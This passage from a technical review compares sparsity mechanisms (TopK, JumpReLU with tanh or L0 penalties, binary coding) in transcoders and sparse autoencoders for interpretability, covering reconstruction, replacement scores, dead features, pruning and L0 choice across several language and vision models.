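|---|---|---|
| Baseline, decoder divided by features | 1.025 s | 1.0× |
| Decoder divided by output dimensions, full multiplication | 0.552 s | 1.9× |
| The same, looking up active features | 0.436 s | 2.4× |
| The same, with a faster lookup routine | 0.355 s | 2.9× |

Dividing the decoder differently accounts for about 70% of the time saved, before the code skips any multiplication by zero. Looking up only the active features then makes each step another 1.6 times faster. Arithmetic falls by a factor of about 56 according to Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, but the time falls much less because the GPUs also have to fetch decoder vectors from memory and communicate with each other.

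Per-Layer TopK could use the same code, since it also has 360 active features on every token. The timings are for the final budget of 360, but the budget is larger during the first quarter of training, up to ten times as large at the start. The saving over a whole run is therefore probably smaller than a factor of 2.9.

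## The five-group comparison on GPT-2 and Llama, and why results disagree

The JumpReLU CLT had the worst reconstruction of the four CLTs for Qwen3-8B. Fifteen months earlier, in August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had found that JumpReLU worked best for CLTs on GPT-2 small. Their study, a collaboration between five research groups, tested three activation functions on PLTs and CLTs.

Each network trained on 100 million tokens. The PLTs had 131,072 features in each layer and the CLTs had 32,768, which gives both roughly the same number of parameters. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a set of PLTs needs 24 matrices (an encoder and a decoder per layer), while a CLT needs 90 (12 encoders and 78 decoders). The PLTs have about 2.4 billion parameters and the CLT about 2.3 billion, each roughly 20 times as many as GPT-2 small.

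The activation functions were ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. Both ReLU and JumpReLU used a tanh penalty, so the difference between them shows what the learned thresholds add. The TopK CLTs kept the same number of features active in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained each type of network at several sparsity levels and plotted replacement score against L0, averaging over 260 curated prompts. GPT-2 gives the first token of any text an unusually large vector, which would distort the graphs, so they put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left the marker out of the attribution.

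On GPT-2, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs at the tested sparsity levels, slightly ahead of ReLU. For PLTs, JumpReLU and TopK were about equal. In a smaller set of runs on Llama 3.2 1B, all three activation functions performed similarly. CLTs beat PLTs on both models, so the choice of architecture had a more consistent effect than the choice of activation function. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between random seeds, so JumpReLU's slight advantage, which appears on only one of the two models, could be chance.

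### Why the tanh penalty is hard to tune

JumpReLU and ReLU need more tuning than TopK, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that the settings interact. The penalty coefficient λ, the constant c inside tanh and the learning rate all affect L0, and a bad combination can leave many features dead. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes CLTs for GPT-2 small that use ReLU instead of JumpReLU for simplicity.

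The earlier one-feature calculation shows how c interferes with λ. With λ fixed at 1, the cut-offs for a feature's ideal magnitude m are:

| c | An active feature stays on if m is above | Keeping it lowers the loss if m is above | A silent feature turns on if m is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 4 |

Raising c from 2 to 8 hardly changes which features are worth keeping, but it makes silent features four times harder to revive. Raising c to make the penalty more like L0 may therefore produce more dead features, even if λ stays the same.

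The learning rate matters because a single update can carry a feature across the barrier between its two stable values. With c = 4 and λ = 1, a feature with an ideal magnitude of 1.5 has its barrier at an activation of 0.16. Adam moves each encoder weight by up to roughly the learning rate in one step. For a 768-dimensional input with Anthropic's scaling, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ changes the activation by about 0.12 per step if every weight moves in the direction that changes it most. Doubling the learning rate would raise that to about 0.24, which is more than 0.16. Real updates average over many tokens and usually change an activation less, but the step size and the barrier are close enough for the learning rate to affect which features survive.

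### Sparsity in training or by pruning

Circuits can also be made sparser after training. Once researchers have built an attribution graph, they usually prune it by removing the features that have little influence on the output they want to explain. To study how much of the sparsity should come from pruning rather than training, Lindsey and colleagues took networks of the same architecture with different L0s and pruned their graphs to different degrees. Whenever they removed a feature, they added its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, so that the replacement score would reflect its removal.

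For a given final graph size, they got the best scores by combining the two methods. Graphs with no pruning did worse, and so did graphs that relied too much on pruning. They estimate that the training L0 should be about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph. For a graph with 20 features per token, the training L0 would be 100 to 200. On a 15-token prompt, the full graph would have 1,500 to 3,000 active features, and pruning would leave 300.

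Token B from the two-token example shows why this helps. Suppose the researcher wants to explain one output, and each feature affects it as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Effect per unit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total effect | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A transcoder trained with k = 2 keeps features 1 and 2, because they contribute most to the reconstruction. They account for 1.0 of the total effect of 3.3, or 30%, and the rest comes from an error node. A transcoder trained with k = 4 also has features 3 and 4, and pruning its graph to two features leaves features 3 and 4, which account for 2.2 of the 3.3, or 67%. The pruned graph captures more of the effect because pruning can select features that matter for this prediction, while training has to select features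 that reconstruct the whole MLP output, including parts that matter only for other predictions.

Pruning too much fails for a different reason. Training puts little pressure on a transcoder with a very high L0 to represent a concept with a single feature. Suppose it splits feature 3 into five features with an effect of 0.3 each, and feature 4 into two with an effect of 0.35 each. Features 1 and 2 are now the two most influential, and the pruned graph is back to 30%.

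This result makes one of TopK's main attractions, hitting an exact L0 in training, less important. A researcher can prune a graph with 452 features per token to the same size as one with 360. However, Zhuo and colleagues scored graphs containing every active feature, so their ranking might change after pruning.

### Lower error without a better graph

Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were closely related within one architecture, and networks with lower error gave better graphs. But the relation differed between architectures. At the same error, a network with skip connections had a lower replacement score than one without them.

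They suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. Its matrix multiplies the layer's whole input, including whatever the earlier transcoders failed to reconstruct. Reconstruction error reflects everything the skip connection gets right, while the replacement score counts only the part that traces back to features.

Suppose that without a skip connection, 70% of a layer's output comes from readable features and 30% from its error node. With a skip connection, the features supply 50%, the skip connection's matrix 40% and the error node 10%. If half of what passes through the matrix comes from earlier error nodes, only the other half is readable, so the readable share is still 50% + 20% = 70%, even though the error node's share has fallen by two thirds. On GPT-2 small, skip PLTs generally had lower replacement scores than ordinary PLTs, except when very few features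 were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, the gain in reconstruction was large enough to give them a net advantage.

The measures diverged further in a fine-tuning experiment. Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in GPT-2 small with skip PLTs at once, then trained the PLTs to match the original model's predictions while still penalizing reconstruction error in each layer.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
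|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| FVU, average over layers | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions became much more accurate, but the replacement score fell slightly. It may have fallen because fine-tuning teaches later transcoders to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. This helps in the KL test, where the transcoders run without correction. In an attribution graph, error nodes restore the original activations, so there is nothing to compensate for. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more weight on reconstruction or a different form of end-to-end training might work better.

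Shabalin and Piotrowski got similarly mixed results with the model's own neurons. Once corrected, the neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but at an L0 between 10 and 100, attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from the Gemma Scope JumpReLU transcoders. Neuron graphs did not have the same disadvantage against TopK transcoders. The TopK and JumpReLU transcoders came from different codebases and differed in more than their activation function, so this difference may not be due to JumpReLU.

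### A check on image models

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compared sparsity mechanisms on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are square patches of the image, plus one token that collects information about the whole image. The study used two versions, B/32 and B/16, whose patches are 32 and 16 pixels wide.

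They trained CLTs with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, with TopK, and with absolute-value TopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero and preserves their signs. Because a feature can then be negative, it can represent two opposite directions. Both versions of TopK used k = 128, and every CLT had 16 times as many features per layer as the encoder has dimensions.

The table shows how much variance each CLT explained, and how often CLIP classified images correctly when the CLT replaced all 12 MLP layers on all tokens. Cells with three numbers give the results for JumpReLU, TopK and absolute-value TopK, in that order.

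| Images | Encoder | Variance explained, % | Original accuracy, % | Accuracy with the CLT, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | B/32 | 88.9 / 91.0 / 88.9 | 61.7 | 49.4 / 51.1 / 48.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | B/16 | 93.7 / 93.7 / 92.0 | 66.0 | 62.5 / 58.8 / 56.7 |
| COCO | B/32 | 89.7 / 91.2 / 89.3 | 43.1 | 38.6 / 39.1 / 40.1 |
| COCO | B/16 | 95.4 / 93.8 / 89.5 | 43.6 | 43.0 / 42.1 / 34.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | B/32 | 89.8 / 90.0 / 85.0 | 80.4 | 71.6 / 68.9 / 60.3 |
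| ImageNet-100 | B/16 | 95.1 / 94.5 / 90.8 | 84.3 | 83.1 / 80.9 / 70.8 |

TopK explained the most variance on B/32 for all three sets of images. On B/16, JumpReLU was ahead on two sets and tied on the third. So the ranking of JumpReLU and TopK can change between two versions of the same encoder, even with the same training settings. Sparsity may explain part of the change, because the penalty doesn't fix JumpReLU's L0, which could differ between the encoders. The results tables don't include JumpReLU's L0.

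The methods also rank differently on reconstruction and accuracy here. On ImageNet-100 with B/32, TopK explained slightly more variance than JumpReLU but kept 2.7 points less accuracy. On COCO with B/32, absolute-value TopK kept the most accuracy despite explaining the least variance.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many predictions change, because a CLT can break some correct predictions and fix some wrong ones. In one CIFAR-100 case in the supplement to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replacing the last five MLP layers on the image patches changed accuracy by only 0.05 points but changed 15% of the predictions. The differences between mechanisms were also small when the CLT replaced only the last two layers or only the extra token.

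### Why JumpReLU leads on GPT-2 and trails on Qwen3-8B

The two language-model studies differ in almost everything except the number of features per layer, which was 32,768 for the CLTs in both.

| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 36 |
| Penalty for JumpReLU | tanh | Quadratic L0 |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 3.2 billion |
| Sparsity | Several L0s per mechanism | 452 for JumpReLU, 360 for TopK |
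| Main measure | Replacement score | FVU |

The results conflict less when the same measure is used to compare JumpReLU with the same alternative. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues ranked CLTs by replacement score and compared JumpReLU with Per-Layer TopK. On Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU also had a slightly better replacement score than Per-Layer TopK and did worse only on reconstruction.

The unequal L0s may account for JumpReLU's small lead on Qwen3-8B. If its FVU rose with fewer features as it did for Cross-Layer TopK, and the error share in the completeness score rose in proportion, a rough estimate of JumpReLU's replacement score with 360 features and the same path length would be 0.58, level with Per-Layer TopK.

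JumpReLU may lead on GPT-2 because its penalty is summed over layers, which lets it use more active features in some layers than in others. Per-Layer TopK can't do this. This would explain why ReLU, which can, came close to JumpReLU. It also fits the result on Qwen3-8B, where sharing TopK's budget across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04. If this explanation is right, the learned thresholds contribute little, and Cross-Layer TopK should match JumpReLU on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues' early trials of TopK across all layers don't show whether it is right.

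This freedom can't explain why JumpReLU reconstructed so badly on Qwen3-8B, where 41.2% of its features were dead. Figures from Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that JumpReLU doesn't have to leave so many dead. They counted the live features in publicly available transcoders, at a layer two thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Type | L0 | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B (Gemma Scope 2) | JumpReLU PLT | 41–47 | 63–74% |
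| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B (Gemma Scope 2) | JumpReLU PLT | 148–154 | 76–81% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | JumpReLU PLT | 19–56 | 85–99% |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU CLT | 9 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK PLT | 52–53 | 97–99% |

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 95% of the features in the JumpReLU PLT were alive. The high share of dead features in Zhuo and colleagues' CLT therefore probably comes from its training recipe or the difficulty of training a large CLT, not from JumpReLU itself. But keeping features alive doesn't guarantee a good transcoder, since Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the Qwen3 transcoders as weak.

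The pre-activation loss, which revives dead features, is one possible explanation for the disagreement. Zhuo and colleagues kept its original coefficient. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a coefficient ten times as large for their own JumpReLU transcoders, and they print the corrected formula. Lindsey and colleagues don't report the share of dead features in their CLTs, so we can't tell whether JumpReLU did better on GPT-2 because fewer of its features were dead.

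The effects of the penalty and the estimator's bandwidth are harder to separate. An L0 penalty depends more on the bandwidth than a tanh penalty does, because it trains only the thresholds. Zhuo and colleagues' bandwidth was about 1.6% of the average length of the input vectors, compared with 0.1% in the first Gemma Scope. The poor reconstruction on Qwen3-8B resembles what Lieberum and colleagues saw in SAEs when the bandwidth was too wide. Neither study varied the penalty or the bandwidth alone, so this explanation is a guess. Training a JumpReLU CLT on Qwen3-8B with a tanh penalty would test it.

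Training length is a less likely explanation. Zhuo and colleagues trained for longer than the two billion tokens that an L0 penalty can need. JumpReLU did well on GPT-2 with 1/32 as much data, although with a penalty that needs less training than L0. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) offers some evidence on data variety, from SAEs for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each was trained for 640 million tokens, including repeats, but the amount of repetition varied. Reconstruction stopped improving for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU once the data contained 40 million distinct activations. The experiment didn't vary the length of training, so it can't show whether JumpReLU needs more steps.

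The same experiment also has the problem of unequal L0s. TopK and BatchTopK explained 68.1% and 68.0% of the variance with 32 active features. JumpReLU explained 76.3%, but with about 100 active features.

Another comparison on SAEs suggests that training recipes can matter more than activation functions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much damage removing a feature does to a language model. Among SAEs of the same width for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU features did slightly more damage than removing TopK features, the reverse of what had appeared across different models. The gap between two JumpReLU recipes was much clearer. Median damage was 2.06 for a community SAE and 0.51 for one from Gemma Scope, on a scale where each unit is a doubling. The paper suggests that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder vectors may explain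 the smaller damage.

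## Whether the mechanism changes what the features mean

Two transcoders with the same L0 and the same reconstruction error can divide a layer's computation into different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 publicly available transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers they imitate. They also trained their own, some with TopK and some with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, which allows a partial comparison of the two mechanisms.

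### Features that copy neurons

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in this study have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input directions instead of one. Its activation is σ(g)u, where g and u are the dot products of the layer's input with a "gate" direction and an "up" direction. For large positive g, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is about gu. This product responds most strongly to changes in the input along

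$$u\,w_{gate} + g\,w_{up}$$

If g and u have similar magnitudes, this direction is close to w_up + w_gate when u is positive and to w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, each with its own encoder and decoder direction.

A transcoder feature is called a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test, with those of the same unit. Matches this close would not arise by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction's best match among all 20,480 units in a layer would have a similarity of only about 0.08.

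Neuron features are a minority in every dictionary, but they fire often. Averaged over the second half of each model's layers, with a threshold of 0.7, they make up 4% to 31% of the dictionary and 14% to 59% of the active features. They exceed half of the active features in only seven of the 13 transcoders, although Shabalin and Piotrowski say they account for over half of all activations in late layers.

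They argue that neuron features may be the only part of a transcoder that consistently reflects how the MLP layer works. Part of their evidence comes from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. For a transcoder, this is the sum of d_i e_iᵀ over the active features, the same matrix that motivated the skip connection. In a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The similarity was also about 0.3 using the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 using all the other features together.

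When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with different random seeds, most of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features. The other features stayed closer to their random starting directions. Their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial values, compared with about zero for neuron features.

An experiment on arithmetic suggests that the other features matter once those that closely match neurons are removed. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 87 features of one transcoder write to a small set of directions that the model uses for addition. Removing the 63 that closely match neurons lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that these are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

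### TopK and JumpReLU features compared

Tests of what transcoders learn have used different sparsity mechanisms. The Jacobian test used only JumpReLU transcoders, while the main results on seeds and initialisation come from TopK transcoders. When Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the seed test with JumpReLU, the result changed.

They trained most of their TopK transcoders with one codebase, and the JumpReLU transcoders and some TopK ones with another. All the transcoders in the table have 262,144 features and imitate layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A feature counts as stable if its encoder and decoder both have a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature from another seed.

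| | TopK, first codebase | TopK, second codebase | JumpReLU, second codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 64 | 64 | About 30 |
| Live features | 259,000 | 83,000 | 202,000 |
| Neuron features | 14,000 | 14,000 | 13,000 |
| Stable features | 21,000 | 28,000 | 67,000 |
| Stable features as a share of live ones | 8% | 34% | 33% |
| Neuron features' share of activations | About 20% | 29% | 47% |

With JumpReLU, there are 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features are not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain the rest. Their conclusion that the stable features are mostly copies of neurons therefore applies to TopK transcoders from the first codebase but not to JumpReLU.

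The two TopK columns have the same k, number of features, language model and training text, but 8% of live features are stable in one codebase and 34% in the other. JumpReLU's figure is almost exactly 34% too. By this measure, the codebase matters far more than the mechanism, which makes hardly any difference. JumpReLU has more stable features in total because more of its features are alive, which doesn't show that they are more reliable. The counts of live features come from a short sample of text, so they probably miss some rare features.

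The starting length of the encoder vectors could explain much of the difference between codebases. In the second codebase, they start about a tenth as long, so an update of a given size changes their direction more. The learning rates also differ, and the first codebase uses Dion, a recent optimiser that makes very different updates from Adam's.

A feature that keeps much of its random starting direction can't count as stable, whatever else it learns. Suppose two features from different seeds have learned the same thing, but each still has a cosine similarity c with its own starting direction. The starting directions are nearly orthogonal, so the similarity between the two encoders is about 1 − c². This is below the stability threshold of 0.7 whenever c is above 0.55. In the first codebase, the values of c for features other than neuron features are spread over almost the whole range, so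 many of these features could not have passed the test.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained one JumpReLU transcoder with the longer starting vectors. Most of its live features turned well away from their starting directions, including those that don't match neurons. The optimiser or the pre-activation loss could be the reason. The pre-activation loss pushes an inactive feature's encoder towards the average input, while TopK's reconstruction loss gives such a feature no gradient. A feature can therefore turn a long way without learning anything specific.

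The share of activations that comes from neuron features is better evidence that the mechanism matters. In the second codebase, that share is 47% with JumpReLU and 29% with TopK. The difference in L0 probably doesn't explain this gap, because lowering k in TopK transcoders reduced the share. JumpReLU with a tanh penalty thus seems to rely more on copies of neurons than TopK does, at least in this one layer.

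Starting directions can have a much larger effect than this. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature's encoder at a neuron's direction, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. These transcoders reached the same loss as ordinary ones, but faster. Training on reconstruction error evidently leaves much of a feature's direction undetermined.

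Such differences can affect a circuit, for example when Gemma 3 4B is prompted to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the relevant Gemma Scope 2 features were all copies of neurons, and one of them fired on both "red" and "transparent", as its neuron does. A TopK transcoder had features that fired only on "red". Their decoder directions combined the same neuron with others, including one that responds to colour words in general. The TopK features were easier to read in this case, but that transcoder also took its data from a different point in the model.

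A JumpReLU transcoder did much better than a TopK one in a test on 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", but JumpReLU may not be the reason. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the one feature that best predicted it, then checked whether the text that activated this feature most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, which uses JumpReLU, on Gemma 3 4B, but for only 2.6% with a TopK transcoder on Qwen3 4B. Switching to the Matryoshka objective, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the output without the rest, raised the TopK figure to 21.7%. McDougall and colleagues mention using Matryoshka training for their SAEs, so it may also have contributed to Gemma Scope 2's result. The higher replacement scores of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders are just as hard to credit to JumpReLU, because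 the training data and code also differed.

### Can L0 be too low?

The transcoders in the table all have an L0 of 64 or less. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that most published SAEs have too few active features, and that this damages what the features represent. If a network is limited to fewer active features than there are concepts present, it can lower its error by merging concepts that occur together. L0 can therefore change what the features mean, though papers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

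For example, suppose concepts A and B have orthogonal directions and a magnitude of 1 when present. Both are present on 40% of tokens, A alone on 10%, B alone on 10%, and neither on the remaining 40%. The network has two features but can use only one per token.

| | Features for A and B | Features for A + B and B |
|---|---|---|
| Error when both are present | 1 | 0 |
| Error when only A is present | 0 | 0.5 |
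| Error when only B is present | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The merged feature has an eighth of the error, but it no longer corresponds to one concept. Training can reach this solution gradually, because turning the feature for A towards B by a small angle φ lowers the error by about 2φ on tokens where both are present and raises it by only φ² on tokens where A is alone. *Sparse but Wrong* proves a general version of this for SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding. If some tokens have more active concepts than the limit allows, the network with one feature per concept is not a local minimum of the error.

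The same thing happened in an experiment with 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the correct SAE would therefore look worse than the wrong one. This is a serious problem for ranking sparsity mechanisms by reconstruction error, because at a low L0 the mechanism with the lowest error could be the one that merges concepts most effectively.

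Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features, but many features remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every feature. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. The usual schedules for k and for the tanh penalty go from dense to sparse, which is the safer direction.

In real models, researchers don't know which features are correct. *Sparse but Wrong* instead measures how similar the decoder vectors are to each other, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features:

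$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here h is the number of features. If several features have each absorbed part of the same concept, their decoder vectors overlap and c_dec rises. In the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also gave its best results at around that L0. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher values, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

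*Sparse but Wrong* compares BatchTopK with Anthropic's version of JumpReLU on another layer of Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. At low L0, the two had similar decoder vectors and similarly poor probing results. BatchTopK had its lowest c_dec at an L0 of around 200, and JumpReLU at an L0 between 250 and 300. At high L0, JumpReLU did clearly better at probing, perhaps because each feature has its own threshold. That advantage helps only researchers who want a high L0, and those who trace circuits usually want a low one.

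Anthropic's recipe also had the advantage of keeping L0 close to the true value of 11 on the artificial data, over a wide range of penalty coefficients. The practitioner who had struggled with the L0 penalty saw this too, and added that L1 SAEs settle near the true L0 even more consistently.

The two-token example suggests why L0 can stay constant while λ changes. With an L0 penalty, four features stay active for any λ between 0.49 and 2.25, because no ideal magnitude lies between 0.7 and 1.5. Artificial data has a similar gap between real concepts, which reduce the error a lot, and superfluous features, which hardly reduce it. In a language model, the usefulness of features probably varies more smoothly, so there would be no such range of λ over which L0 stays constant. Researchers at Anthropic still had to find λ by trial for their CLTs.

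These experiments used only SAEs, so they don't establish that a low L0 harms transcoders or that a tanh penalty finds the right L0 for them. The argument about merging should still apply, because it depends on the limit and the decoder, not on whether the target is the network's own input. Merging also resembles the shortcut in CLTs, where one feature writes the results of two steps so that one fewer feature is active.

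The figure of 200 is less likely to carry over to transcoders. The Gemma and Llama SAEs had to represent all the information at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder only represents what one MLP layer adds. The best L0 also depends on the number of features. For an SAE with only 25 features, the best L0 on the artificial data was about 7.6 instead of 11. Computing c_dec for transcoders trained at several L0s would be a simple check, since it needs only the decoder.

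### Features that fire often

A feature that fires on half of all tokens is hard to summarise in a short explanation. Each mechanism discourages such features to a degree that depends on how strongly they fire. The table gives the average penalty per token for such a feature, in units of λ and with a decoder vector of unit length.

| Penalty | Value 0.1 | Value 1 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
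| tanh with c = 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L0 with an extra frequency term, f₀ = 10% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

L1 penalizes a frequent feature lightly if its activations are weak and heavily if they are strong. Tanh and L0 penalize a strong activation no more than a moderate one, so a frequent feature can carry a lot of information in its exact value without a higher penalty. TopK and BatchTopK also put no penalty on the size of the values they select. This may be why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more very frequent features in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, whose training still includes an L1 penalty.

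Only the extra frequency term, which Gemma Scope 2 includes in a modified form, directly penalizes features that activate often. TopK has no penalty that could include such a term, but researchers could add it as a separate loss.

A feature isn't bad just because it fires often. Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as the others on average, and they match the MLP layer's behaviour best. In the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, with an L0 of about 47, an average neuron feature in the later layers fires on roughly one token in 750. A penalty on features active on more than 10% of tokens would not affect most of these.

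### Weak activations and binary transcoders

A feature can have a clear meaning when it fires strongly and none when it fires weakly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* describes a TopK skip transcoder feature that fired mostly inside documentation in Python code. In the weakest 30% of its activation range, it also fired in many other contexts.

To remove weak activations, the study trained binary transcoders, in which every active feature has the value 1. TopK selects the features as usual, and a second step replaces each positive value with 1. Training uses a straight-through estimator based on the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1.

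A binary feature always writes the same vector. In the two-token example, feature 1 should have a magnitude of 5.0 on token A and 4.0 on token B, so its best fixed magnitude is 4.5. If the only other activations are features 2 and 3 on token B, the total error is 1.49, compared with 0.99 when magnitudes can vary. Feature 2 can no longer fire weakly on token A, where its ideal magnitude is 0.6. Activating it there at its fixed magnitude of 3.0 would give an error of 5.76, compared with 0.36 if it stays off.

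The main experiments used skip transcoders for SmolLM2 135M at several values of k, with three seeds each. Llama 3.1 explained and scored 100 features in each of four layers, much as in Paulo and colleagues' tests. When all features were weighted equally, binary features scored at least as well as ordinary ones in every layer and at every k shown. When features were weighted by how often they fire, binary features often scored worse. Binary features also increased the language model's loss more than ordinary ones did.

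The two averages differ because the binary transcoders had more features that fired extremely often, and these were hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. The weighted average is more relevant to circuit analysis because an attribution graph contains the features active on a prompt, so frequent features appear in more graphs.

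*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* suggests that the information in weak activations moved into features that fire often, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. The results fit this explanation but could also have another. Some quantities vary continuously, such as a character's position in a line of text. A binary transcoder has to represent them with combinations of fixed vectors, which may require features that fire very often even if the original representation was perfectly clear.

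These results also suggest a possible drawback of TopK. It keeps a fixed number of features on every token, so it has to keep weak ones such as feature 2 on token A. If weak activations tend to be harder to interpret, it may add uninterpretable features on simple tokens. The binary experiments can't test this because both kinds of transcoder used TopK.

### What automated scores can and can't rank

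The reversal between weighted and unweighted averages shows that an automated interpretability score depends on the averaging method as well as the features. It also depends on the choice of excerpts. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two features and asked which feature another excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts covered the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. A mechanism that removes weak activations could therefore score better on one version of this test but not the other.

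Even a perfect score can be misleading. One binary feature, with an explanation about the verb "search", scored perfectly in both detection and fuzzing. But it didn't fire on other instances of "search" in the same excerpts that activated it. The tests missed this because their negative examples were random text, which rarely contains the word. Text about searching that doesn't activate the feature would have been a harder test.

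Most tests also use equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, although real text contains far more non-activating ones. Suppose an explanation matches 95% of activating excerpts and 5% of the others. In a balanced test, 95% of the excerpts it matches activate the feature. If only one excerpt in a hundred activates the feature, that falls to 16%. If two mechanisms produce features that fire at different rates, their explanations could therefore score the same but differ greatly in practical value.

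Dead features have no activating excerpts to explain, so they don't count toward the average. The 41% of features that were dead in the JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B would therefore not directly lower its average.

A feature can be easy to interpret without being important to the model. In one layer of SmolLM2 135M, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* sorted the features of a binary transcoder into groups by interpretability score, with about the same number of activations in each. Removing any one group increased the model's loss by nearly the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores, whose removal increased it more.

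The interpretability tests of Dunefsky and colleagues, those of Paulo and colleagues, and the main binary experiments each used a single sparsity mechanism, so their results can't be used to rank mechanisms. A direct test would score TopK and JumpReLU transcoders from the same codebase at the same L0. It would sample features in proportion to how often they fire and use negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones.
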